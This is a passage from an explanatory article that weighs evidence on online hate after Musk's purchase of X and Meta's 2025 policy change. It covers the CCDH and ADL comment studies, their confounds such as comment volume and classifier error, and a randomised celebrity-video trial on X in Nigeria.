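Musk's claim concerned views, but Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes, which tend to rise and fall with views. Hateful posts averaged 2.4 likes before the purchase and 2.7 after it, so there is no sign that X was hiding them more effectively. Musk promised in November 2022 to limit their reach, but the company published its detailed policy and introduced visible labels only in April 2023, two months before the data end. X also uses its own definition of hate speech and treats "cisgender", a common word for people who aren't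 transgender, as a slur, so its figures might fall while those of outside researchers rise.

### Facebook after January 2025

Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful items in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest quarterly figure since 2018. Meta later reported that hateful content's share of views had held steady and that it was making fewer enforcement mistakes. If the share did hold steady while Facebook removed far less hateful content, many of the earlier removals had made little difference to what people saw. But Meta used different versions of its rule for the 2024 and 2025 figures, so they are not directly comparable.

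The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments about 100 members of Congress, from the six months before Meta's change and the six months after it, according to The Star. WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) reported that an AI system trained for the purpose then marked the comments that probably broke Meta's current rules. ASIS International (2026) gives the totals for all three rules.

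| Rule that the comments probably broke | Six months before | Six months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3-fold |
| Violence and incitement | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2-fold |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5-fold |
| All three | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3-fold |

CCDH judged both periods by the same rules, so the new wording can't explain the increase. Mistakes by the AI system could explain some of it. If the system wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless comments as hateful, it would produce about 8,000 false cases in eight million comments, more than CCDH's whole count for the first period. Even at a steady error rate, false cases would increase as people wrote more comments.

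The main question is therefore how much the number of comments grew. Hateful comments would have stayed the same share of the total if people had written about 1.5 million comments in the first six months and 6.5 million in the second. Growth that large is conceivable. The second period began with Trump's return to office and months of fights in Congress, and Meta had announced in January that it would show people more political content after years of limiting it. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that threats against Trump also rose, from 800 to 1,900.

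Hateful comments grew much faster than bullying, though, and an increase in the total number of comments would by itself have raised every kind of abuse by about the same factor. Either people wrote a different mix of comments or Facebook left more of the hateful ones up. News about immigration could have changed the mix, so the difference doesn't prove that Meta's enforcement was responsible. If CCDH collected all the comments at once, Facebook also had longer to delete the older ones, which could make the growth in abuse look larger than it was.

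Meta cited its steady prevalence figure in reply and said it couldn't address the claims without seeing the full research. That figure doesn't contradict CCDH's, because it is a share of all views on Facebook, and 30,000 comments about politicians could appear without changing it.

The Anti-Defamation League published a similar study in May 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, it examined 337,763 comments posted between 1 January and 7 April on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy* reported that these politicians received an average of 6.5 antisemitic comments a day until 4 February and nearly five times as many afterwards. ADL (2025) attributed the increase to Meta's change of policy.

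The total number of comments rose about eightfold over the same period, so the antisemitic share fell by roughly two fifths. The rise in antisemitic comments still matters to the politicians and their staff, who have to deal with every comment. But it is poor evidence that weaker enforcement had an effect, because a page with eight times as many comments would be expected to get about eight times as many antisemitic ones.

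The timing also suggests that the news played a part. Meta announced its change on 7 January, four weeks before the jump. On 4 February, Trump, standing beside Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, proposed that the United States take over Gaza, which would have drawn angry comments to Jewish politicians' pages under any moderation policy. But Meta may have needed a few weeks to put its new enforcement into practice. Counting comments about the same politicians on another company's platform would help separate the two explanations, because the news reached every platform but Meta's change applied only to its own.

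Three advocacy groups surveyed 7,000 people on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and most said they felt less safe than before Meta's policy change, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*. One of the groups, GLAAD, had already condemned the new policy. The much-publicised announcement may itself have made people more fearful, even if the number of hateful posts didn't grow.

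### A randomised trial on X

Researchers outside a company can't choose at random which posts it deletes, but they can choose at random who receives an advertisement. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had posted, shared or liked hateful posts about Nigerian ethnic groups. The researchers randomly assigned clusters of connected users to a treatment or control group. For 20 weeks from November 2023, X could show the treatment group a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities called for better relations between ethnic groups.

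People in the treatment group posted or shared 2.5% fewer hateful posts than people in the control group. X delivered the video to only 45.8% of the treatment group, so the reduction among those who received it was about 5.5% (2.5 ÷ 0.458). About three quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so elections, riots and changes at X should have affected both groups alike.

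The trial tested persuasion, so it can't show what removing posts would have done. The treatment group also posted 4.6% less overall, so hateful posts didn't become a smaller share of what they wrote. The video had no clear effect on the half of users whose earlier posts were the most hateful.
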